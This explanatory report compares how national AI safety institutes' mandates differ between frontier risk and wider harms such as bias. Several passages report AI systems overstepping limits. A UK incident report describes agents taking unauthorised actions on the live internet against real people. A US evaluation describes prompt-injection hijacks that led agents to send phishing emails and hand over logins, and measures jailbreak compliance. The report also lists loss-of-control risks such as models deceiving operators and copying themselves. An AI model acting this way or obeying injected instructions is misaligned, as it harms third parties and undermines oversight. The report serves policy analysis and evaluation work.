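# How the mandates of national AI safety institutes differ: frontier risk and wider harms

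## What AI safety institutes are and how to compare their mandates

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies AI systems and tests them for safety. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union followed over the next year or so. The EU's body is called the AI Office and also enforces law. All seven work on advanced AI and belong to one international network, but their governments have given them different jobs. Some limited their institute to severe dangers from the most capable models, while others added work on bias, effects on society, content, technical standards or enforcing rules on companies. A body's mandate is the task set by its founding or governing documents, which may be broader or narrower than what its staff do in practice.

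### Why governments founded them

By 2023 a few companies were building general-purpose AI models whose abilities they could not reliably predict, and governments had few ways to find out independently what those models could do. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Companies did most of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Variengien and Martinet add in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that developers had no standard approach to the quality of these tests, and that some tests that bear on national security require sensitive information that only authorised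 government staff may handle.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 26 October the prime minister announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The institute's founding paper came out on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States also launched its institute.

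### Frontier risk and wider harms

Much of the later vocabulary goes back to how the hosts of that summit defined its scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, said that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and offered a very broad one, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic. It then limited the agenda to two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control, arising mainly from "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to each country's domestic policy and to forums already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

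Frontier risk is severe harm that frontier models make possible, either through misuse (for weapons or cyberattacks, say) or through loss of control, when people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *Incident Report* of August 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a small early sign of this risk. Staff had set AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. They had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

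Wider harms are those that do not depend on a catastrophe, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and psychological harm. For example, someone who uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent seriously harms her, but this takes only an ordinary model and involves no loss of control over AI. Narayan (2026) classed his ban on this practice as protection from "new social harms" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the UK's AI minister.

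Frontier risk and wider harms overlap, most clearly in manipulation. A chatbot that can shift people's political opinions could serve a hostile state's disinformation campaign, but it could also erode public trust without any hostile state being involved. The British institute's founding paper listed persuasion both among capabilities that malicious actors could exploit and among effects on society. The AI Security Institute has since published a study in *Science* on AI persuasion, and officials concerned with either kind of harm could use the results. So an institute restricted to frontier risk may still test for manipulation, perhaps in much the same way but for a different reason.

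### Four questions to put to a mandate

A mandate can be wide in one respect and narrow in another, so it helps to ask separately which AI systems it covers, which harms it covers, what functions the institute performs, and whether the institute can compel anyone.

Which systems count as "frontier" changes over time. Under the Bletchley definition, a model that qualified in 2023 stops qualifying as more capable ones appear, even though it has become no safer. The summit's organisers also considered some narrow systems, built for a single task, because these can have dangerous capabilities too. A mandate for "AI" in general avoids the moving threshold but covers almost everything.

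The parts of a mandate that mention harms need the closest reading, because a government may name a harm such as bias as something its institute must test for, as a subject for research, or only as background. These are very different commitments, even when the wording is the same.

The functions are testing, research, standards, coordination and enforcement. Few bodies perform all of them. Japan's institute, for example, announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on evaluations by its foreign partners. Araujo and colleagues divide standards work into developing standards, where experts identify good practice and write it down, and setting them, where an organisation turns the guidelines into rules, often enforceable ones. A voluntary standard is one that no law obliges a company to follow.

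Most institutes cannot compel developers to cooperate. They can carry out pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release, only if the developer grants access. The US institute secured this cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI through agreements in August 2024. That spring, journalists had reported that some companies were not cooperating with the British institute's requests, but the institute denied this. The depth of access also matters. Variengien and Martinet distinguish sending queries to a finished model from examining its internals, and testing a model before its developer has tuned it from testing it afterwards. Of the seven institutes compared here, only the EU's AI Office can request information from companies and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

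### The seven bodies and their documents

The texts that set out the seven bodies' mandates also differ in authority. The British founding paper is a command paper, which ministers formally present to Parliament. It records government policy but is not legislation, so a later government can depart from it. An agency strategy, like the one the US institute issued in 2024, has less authority because the agency's own leadership can rewrite it. A press statement may be the first and only public account of a new task, but officials write it to announce the task rather than define it. A plan adopted by a cabinet commits the ministries under it until a later cabinet replaces it. A statute is the only one of these texts that can create legal duties for companies, and repealing it requires the legislature to act.

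In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter asking Congress to authorise the US institute in law, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The signatories argued that legislation would give the institute's role "much needed certainty". The type of document also matters when comparing mandates, because the omission of discrimination is probably significant in a statute's list of duties but perhaps not in a press officer's announcement.

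| Jurisdiction | Founded | Host | Founding or early governing document | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Policy paper presented to Parliament, November 2023 | AI Security Institute |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | Agency strategy (*Strategic Vision*), May 2024 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
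| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission, directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | Commission decision, early 2024; powers under the AI Act | European AI Office |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The institute's own overview slides, June 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | May 2024, by designation of a centre dating from 2022 | Digital Trust Centre, under the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government factsheet, May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
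| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Federal budget, April 2024 | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Announcement at the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | AI Safety Institute |

### The "first wave" and what became of it

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the best-known classification of these bodies in October 2024. In it, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than for all government work on AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, supported by research, standards and cooperation with industry and other governments.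 But the three differed greatly. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then, while the American institute had the most detailed plans.

Araujo and colleagues thought the narrowness was a strength. They argued that sectoral agencies could better handle AI's effects on their own fields, but that the most advanced models changed so fast that governments needed a small, expert body to keep up with them, free of the procedures and political disputes that come with regulatory power. This argument is more about which systems an institute should cover and what work it should do than about which harms it should consider, so it does not by itself rule out testing frontier models for bias. The British founding paper had provided for such tests.

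The three researchers set the other bodies apart for two reasons. The EU's AI Office has an AI safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes, but it had a "much broader and stronger mandate" because it also regulates AI across the European market. Singapore had given an existing centre a new role and Canada had published almost nothing about its plans, so the researchers had too little information to tell whether either would come to resemble the first wave. South Korea had only announced an institute and does not appear in their table. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, is blunter about the EU. It has a section titled "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute" and suggests that a new, more scientific institution might do the safety work better.

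Much of this has changed in two years. Canada and South Korea have opened their institutes, and by July 2026 the Canadian and Singaporean institutes were both publishing advice for evaluators. Canada's advice covered how much to disclose about a test, and Singapore's covered how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Both are examples of the work first-wave institutes do, however broad their mandates are.

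The first wave of institutes has also become somewhat less uniform. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same that June. The British institute moved to the centre of government in July 2026, when ministers broke up its old department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In 2024 a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute was responsible for setting standards in Britain. In October 2026 Narayan promised the AI Security Institute "a significant role" in shaping a collective understanding of technical standards, and said that the government would legislate wherever necessary.

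The American body has moved furthest from being a technical institute at some distance from politics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute its findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year.

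### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are the seven bodies in the table and those of Australia, France and Kenya. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent in Seoul but did not become members.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities in its mission statement: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common testing practices (including joint exercises), shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members committed to pursuing these "in line with our mandates", so no member had to widen or narrow its mandate to join.

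In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change as part of a trend. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's stated purpose is now to build shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The network had the same name and members when it met again in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that by then the network had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making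 results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities, all of which institutes can agree on without agreeing on which harms to measure.

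## The United Kingdom and the United States: from wide lists of harms to security risks

The British and American institutes, the two oldest, both began with long lists of harms, which their governments shortened in 2025. Britain dropped bias but kept loss of control, while the United States dropped both.

### The British founding paper

In November 2023 the UK government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This covered almost any harm, since a new model could surprise a government by helping someone make a weapon or by changing how voters get their news. The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Despite its broad mission, the institute would not regulate AI, declare any system "safe"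 or be responsible for decisions to release one.

The paper named four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** abilities that could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning", effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and "systemic discrimination".
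- **System safety and security:** how well a system's safeguards hold up against attack.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

The institute was therefore meant to test for bias. The government expected AI's existing harms to grow as more people used it, and planned to look for them both before and after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. Bias also came up in the research plans, which included techniques for analysing training data. This went well beyond the agenda of the Bletchley summit, where the same government had left bias and misinformation to other forums. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government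 agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

However, the paper described the four areas only as "likely" subjects of early evaluations, and it allowed the institute to adjust its activities within its mission. A later minister could therefore drop one of the areas without breaking any formal commitment.

### Kyle's letter and statement

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in two documents that are not entirely consistent.

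In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said that the change brought the government into line with what the public expected of such a body. The letter reads like a decision about future work, but in his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

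Kyle said his department was handling bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias, the job the 2023 paper had given the institute.

He also added a criminal misuse team to study crime and security threats with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and he named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes that AI could enable. These crimes do not depend on a catastrophe, and criminals can commit many of them with ordinary models, so the 2025 mandate covers more than frontier risk. It is better described as a security mandate, since it includes crimes such as fraud but leaves out injustices such as biased hiring tools.

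Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported at the time of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. But in both his letter and his statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

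### Had the priorities really stayed the same?

Kyle's claim is partly true, because weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were in the institute's mandate from the start. In February 2024, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) singled out chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence as the misuse risks that could cause large-scale harm. When the institute changed its name, its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its "focus from the start has been on security".

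His own progress report suggests that account is incomplete. It listed societal impacts as one of four testing areas, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards, and announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as a research director to lead that work. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also looked at whether AI might reinforce social biases when used in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics.

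Even so, bias seems to have been getting less attention before Kyle arrived. When Hogarth described the societal work in early 2024, he mentioned how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use the systems for. He did not mention bias or discrimination, although the founding paper had listed both only three months earlier.

The AI Security Institute's current list of research areas suggests that Kyle removed less than his critics feared. Its examples are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Under human influence, researchers study how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, which continues the work on manipulation that the 2023 paper had put under societal impacts. Under societal resilience, they study how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI. Bias,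 discrimination and privacy don't appear, though the list gives only examples. Together with Kyle's letter, it makes fairly clear that the institute kept its work on social effects that could also be security concerns and dropped its work on those that mostly concern fairness.

### The British critics

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI institute. He said the government had previously promised to tackle such harms through that institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan to address them. He also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

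Birtwistle was right about the earlier promise, but the scandals are weaker support for giving the job to this institute. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases involved automated systems for welfare and childcare benefits, not frontier models, so testing the most advanced chatbots before release would probably not have prevented them. The cases do show that somebody in government needs to examine such systems.

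Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, feared by contrast that the institute would handle security badly. She welcomed signs that it might investigate the use of frontier models in defence, but warned that under "the banner of security" officials might apply superficial scrutiny and clear systems for military use before they were ready. Frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, and adversaries can extract the sensitive data used to train them. She wanted independent evaluations, insulated from partnerships with industry.

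Kyle told critics that the institute's work "won't change", but this does not answer Khlaaf. He presented partnerships with frontier companies as a strength because they let the government run tests. When the government announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the institute tests, to explore using the company's AI in public services. None of this shows that the institute has treated any company leniently, but the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

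### The American strategy and its replacement

The US institute also began with a broad mandate. Its *Strategic Vision* of May 2024 covered individual rights, public safety and national security, along with human oversight of AI and societal-level impacts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute was to advance that science, spread good practice and support other organisations working on safety. Raimondo said she wanted societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI.

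Her successor, Howard Lutnick, used very different language on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks:

- developing guidelines for the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards;
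- making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks;
- comparing American and adversary systems, and tracking the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- coordinating evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
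- representing American interests abroad, both against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and in favour of US dominance of AI standards.

The statement drops individual rights and societal impacts, as one might expect from Lutnick's remarks, but it also drops human oversight, the part of the 2024 strategy closest to loss of control. The centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours those that testers can already show in a working model. The statement mentions backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, which is a concern about sabotage by a foreign developer rather than about a model that escapes its own developer's control.

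The American government dropped bias from its institute's mandate, but it also dropped one of the two main routes to catastrophe. The tasks it added, watching competitors and resisting foreign regulation, serve trade and industrial policy rather than preventing harm from frontier models. A government that drops bias is therefore not necessarily focusing more on catastrophic risk.

### What the centre tests in Chinese models

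The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how staff put the new mandate into practice. They compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They measured ability, cost, security, political content and adoption.

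The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security differences were much larger. Staff tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated workplace by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on frontier American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over login details. When staff used a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

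The political test measured how often a model repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were not always high. In one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

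In most countries' documents, political misinformation would count as a wider harm, but it remains in the American mandate as a form of foreign influence. The American models were also tested, but only for comparison, and a test of one party's narratives cannot show whether a model is slanted in some other direction.

In November 2025 the centre repeated this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Staff had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

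By July 2026 the political test was gone, at least from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered general ability, cyber ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Mythos Preview. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek had been much more vulnerable. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the 10 attack-development tasks that staff gave it without openly malicious wording. Its safeguards offer limited protection in any case, because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it themselves, and remove them.

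### A second new name and a halt to publication

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate has hardly changed, although the new name suggests a concern with machines that surpass people. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks, including the focus on demonstrable risks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

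The centre's independence and openness are in more doubt than its list of tasks. Its staff report informally to the White House, and an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November describes a chaotic year in which the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head has since also served as acting director.

The record since the summer mostly supports the Associated Press's report that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. The halt probably wasn't complete then, because NIST published its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. Perhaps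 the instruction did not cover Chinese models, or officials made an exception. There is little sign of new public assessments after July. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item under news on the centre's page.

### The bill to put the centre into law

All these changes were possible because the centre's mandate rests on executive decisions. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would give it a statutory basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. It would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

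The duties in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) largely follow the 2025 statement. The centre would test and improve security measures, evaluate American and adversary systems, support voluntary standards and compare American progress with that of adversaries. The amendment adds radiological and nuclear threats to the chemical, biological and cyber ones. The centre could make voluntary agreements for both classified and unclassified evaluations. The director would define which AI systems the law covers, based on their implications for national or economic security, and would therefore have considerable influence over the breadth of the mandate.

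The bill would give the centre no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. No level of American government could use information that companies share with the centre to regulate those companies' related activities. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would not by itself end a halt like the one in 2026. The section would expire five years after enactment.

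The committee's members agreed to amendments that would widen the mandate. According to the House Science Committee, the centre would assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI. The members also added standards for AI agents and research on explaining how models work. These changes would bring back some of the concern with loss of control that Lutnick's list lacks. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding assessments of child safety, a wider harm, but that amendment was withdrawn.

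The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, double the maximum Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte himself thought this "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Britain's institute has £66 million a year.

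The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

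## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada: frontier risks alongside wider harms

In 2025, Britain and the United States narrowed the range of harms their institutes covered, while Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada kept working on subjects such as bias, deepfakes and how well AI handles languages other than English. Japan and South Korea have since added a good deal of security work.

### Japan

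The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, mainly to support other organisations. In slides from that June, the institute gave itself three roles: helping the government with surveys, evaluation methods and standards; acting as a hub for companies and universities; and working with safety bodies abroad. It said it would set its scope "flexibly" across social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data.

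These are subjects rather than harms. The slides have no list of dangers like the one in the British founding paper, and they don't mention weapons or loss of control. The planned tasks are a little more specific. The technology team would collect information on bias, disinformation and synthetic content, and develop methods for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A security team would study how to protect AI.

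The Japan AI Safety Institute's definition of AI safety is just as broad. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, along with "societal risks", which include physical, psychological and economic ones. The hosts of the Bletchley summit had used the same three adjectives before limiting their agenda to misuse and loss of control. The report's reason for this breadth is that AI's impact "spans society, employment, culture, and much more". The institute's structure probably encourages breadth too, since twelve ministries and agencies take part, including those for health, agriculture and defence, and each has its own worries about AI.

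So far it has mostly given businesses practical help. In September 2025 it released free software and datasets that companies can use to test their AI systems against its guides, and about ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. It also works with other companies on evaluating robots and healthcare systems. This work may well make ordinary products safer, but the government learns little from it about what a new frontier model can do.

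In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, the Cabinet Office (2026) judged that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. The institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop a testing tool, which it published under its own name. It was not checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's thinking. The Cabinet Office attributed this to a shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute producing only guides for companies.

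It then had 31 staff, some shared with other organisations. The government had set aside ¥8.8 billion for the expansion and planned for 60 staff within a year and 100 by fiscal 2028. Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, had asked for 200 in December 2025, to match Britain.

The institute also seems to have dropped its early position that it was "not an R&D organization". Its July 2026 slides omit that line and show an "Evaluation & Research Team" (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The five-part scope remains, so the government has changed what the institute does more than which subjects it covers.

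Japan's cabinet approved a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026 with a larger role for the institute, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In the June draft, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), officials wanted the institute to evaluate the cybersecurity performance of AI models and to examine "high-performance AI" to deter threats to national security. They were particularly worried about AI agents that find unknown software flaws and attack them without human help. The draft gave the lead on misinformation and young people's safety to other parts of government.

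Even so, Japan is not simply copying the British mandate of 2025. The Cabinet Office's April roadmap lists tests of whether AI can help make chemical and biological weapons on the same line as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute would also give technical support to government investigations under Japan's 2025 AI law, including those into discrimination in hiring and education caused by biased AI. If the plans go ahead, Japan will have added frontier risk to a broad mandate without removing much from it. It is unclear whether 60 or even 100 people could do all of this.

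### South Korea

South Korea's institute had loss of control in its mandate from the day it opened, 27 November 2024. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead the country's research on risks such as abuse of AI and loss of control over it. Asia Business Daily's article on the opening ceremony, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, sorted the risks into technical limitations (malfunctions, hallucinations and bias), loss of control (AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence) and human misuse (harmful information, hacking and deepfakes).

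The Korea AI Safety Institute's web pages divide these risks by function. *AI Safety Assessment* covers risks that need "national-level management", such as models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing safety mechanisms or copying themselves without permission. It does not mention bias, which appears in *AI Safety Research* along with deepfake detection, defence against cyberattacks and alignment. *AI Safety Policy* adds studies of how AI affects the economy, employment and the environment.

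On paper, the evaluation work is about as narrow as Britain's, while the research and policy work is much broader. Staff haven't kept strictly to this division, though. Kim Myung-joo, the director, said at the opening that the institute would also run evaluations on deepfakes, for which it already had a budget.

Kim explained the institute's purpose largely in terms of trade. He called it a collaborative body rather than a regulator, and said it would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles abroad. He also hoped Korean law would be compatible with the EU's AI Act. An institute that helps exporters satisfy foreign rules cannot work only on catastrophic risks, because the EU's rules also cover harms such as discrimination in hiring.

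South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gave the country's AI safety institute a basis in law. Under Article 12, the institute's purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). That purpose is broad enough to cover both bioweapons and faulty payment systems. The institute was already more than a year old, so the Act did not give it a new task, but its mandate no longer depends on a press statement or a web page.

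The larger change was for companies. The Act includes safety duties for frontier AI, which officials called a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. It also regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending, healthcare and student assessment, as listed in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The science ministry has said it will wait a year before fining anyone, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

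In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF proposed amending Article 12 of the Act so that the institute could test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor incidents and publish its findings. ITIF objected to the law's use of computing power to decide which models were risky, and argued that oversight should depend on how systems perform in the real world. The amendment would move the institute's testing towards wider harms, since a hiring tool can discriminate even if it is far from the frontier.

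The new law has not solved the institute's main practical problem, getting access to models. Kim said in November 2026 that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that it would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules (interview with Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, ZDNet Korea). The institute supplies evidence but cannot approve or stop a launch, which is up to companies and the government.

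It has made some progress by agreement. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of frontier AI and of AI in high-risk fields, Park (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. By October its staff were testing new Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to Jung (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. It has also evaluated the models in a government programme to build Korean foundation models, and helped to assess AI systems before the National Assembly and the Korean internet company Kakao started using them. Kim pointed out that foreign scores are not enough, because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English.

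The South Korean institute has a very small team for all this work. Only six people there do technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The Japanese institute's annual report gives about 200 as the British institute's total staff, so Edaily's comparison may exaggerate the gap with Britain, but the gap is large either way.

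Kim accepts that the institute cannot do every evaluation. Testing whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted, he said, and he wants specialist companies to cover particular fields with the institute's help. The institute also plans to open a website, as early as the start of 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. Eighty volunteers began reporting errors and dangerous cases in November. The mandates of the institutes in London and Washington include nothing like this, and it is hard to see how a body that dealt only with frontier risk would justify it.

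### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre, which was already researching trust in technology, had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The government's factsheet lists four research areas for the institute: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance" (ways of establishing where content came from and whether it is genuine), and governance and policy.

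The factsheet therefore organised the mandate by research field and did not specify how to divide effort between catastrophic and everyday risks. The government said it set up the institute to fill gaps in the global science of AI safety and give its policymakers scientific advice. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that rely on their research communities and on guidance that organisations can readily apply, whereas Britain and the United States build up testing ability inside government.

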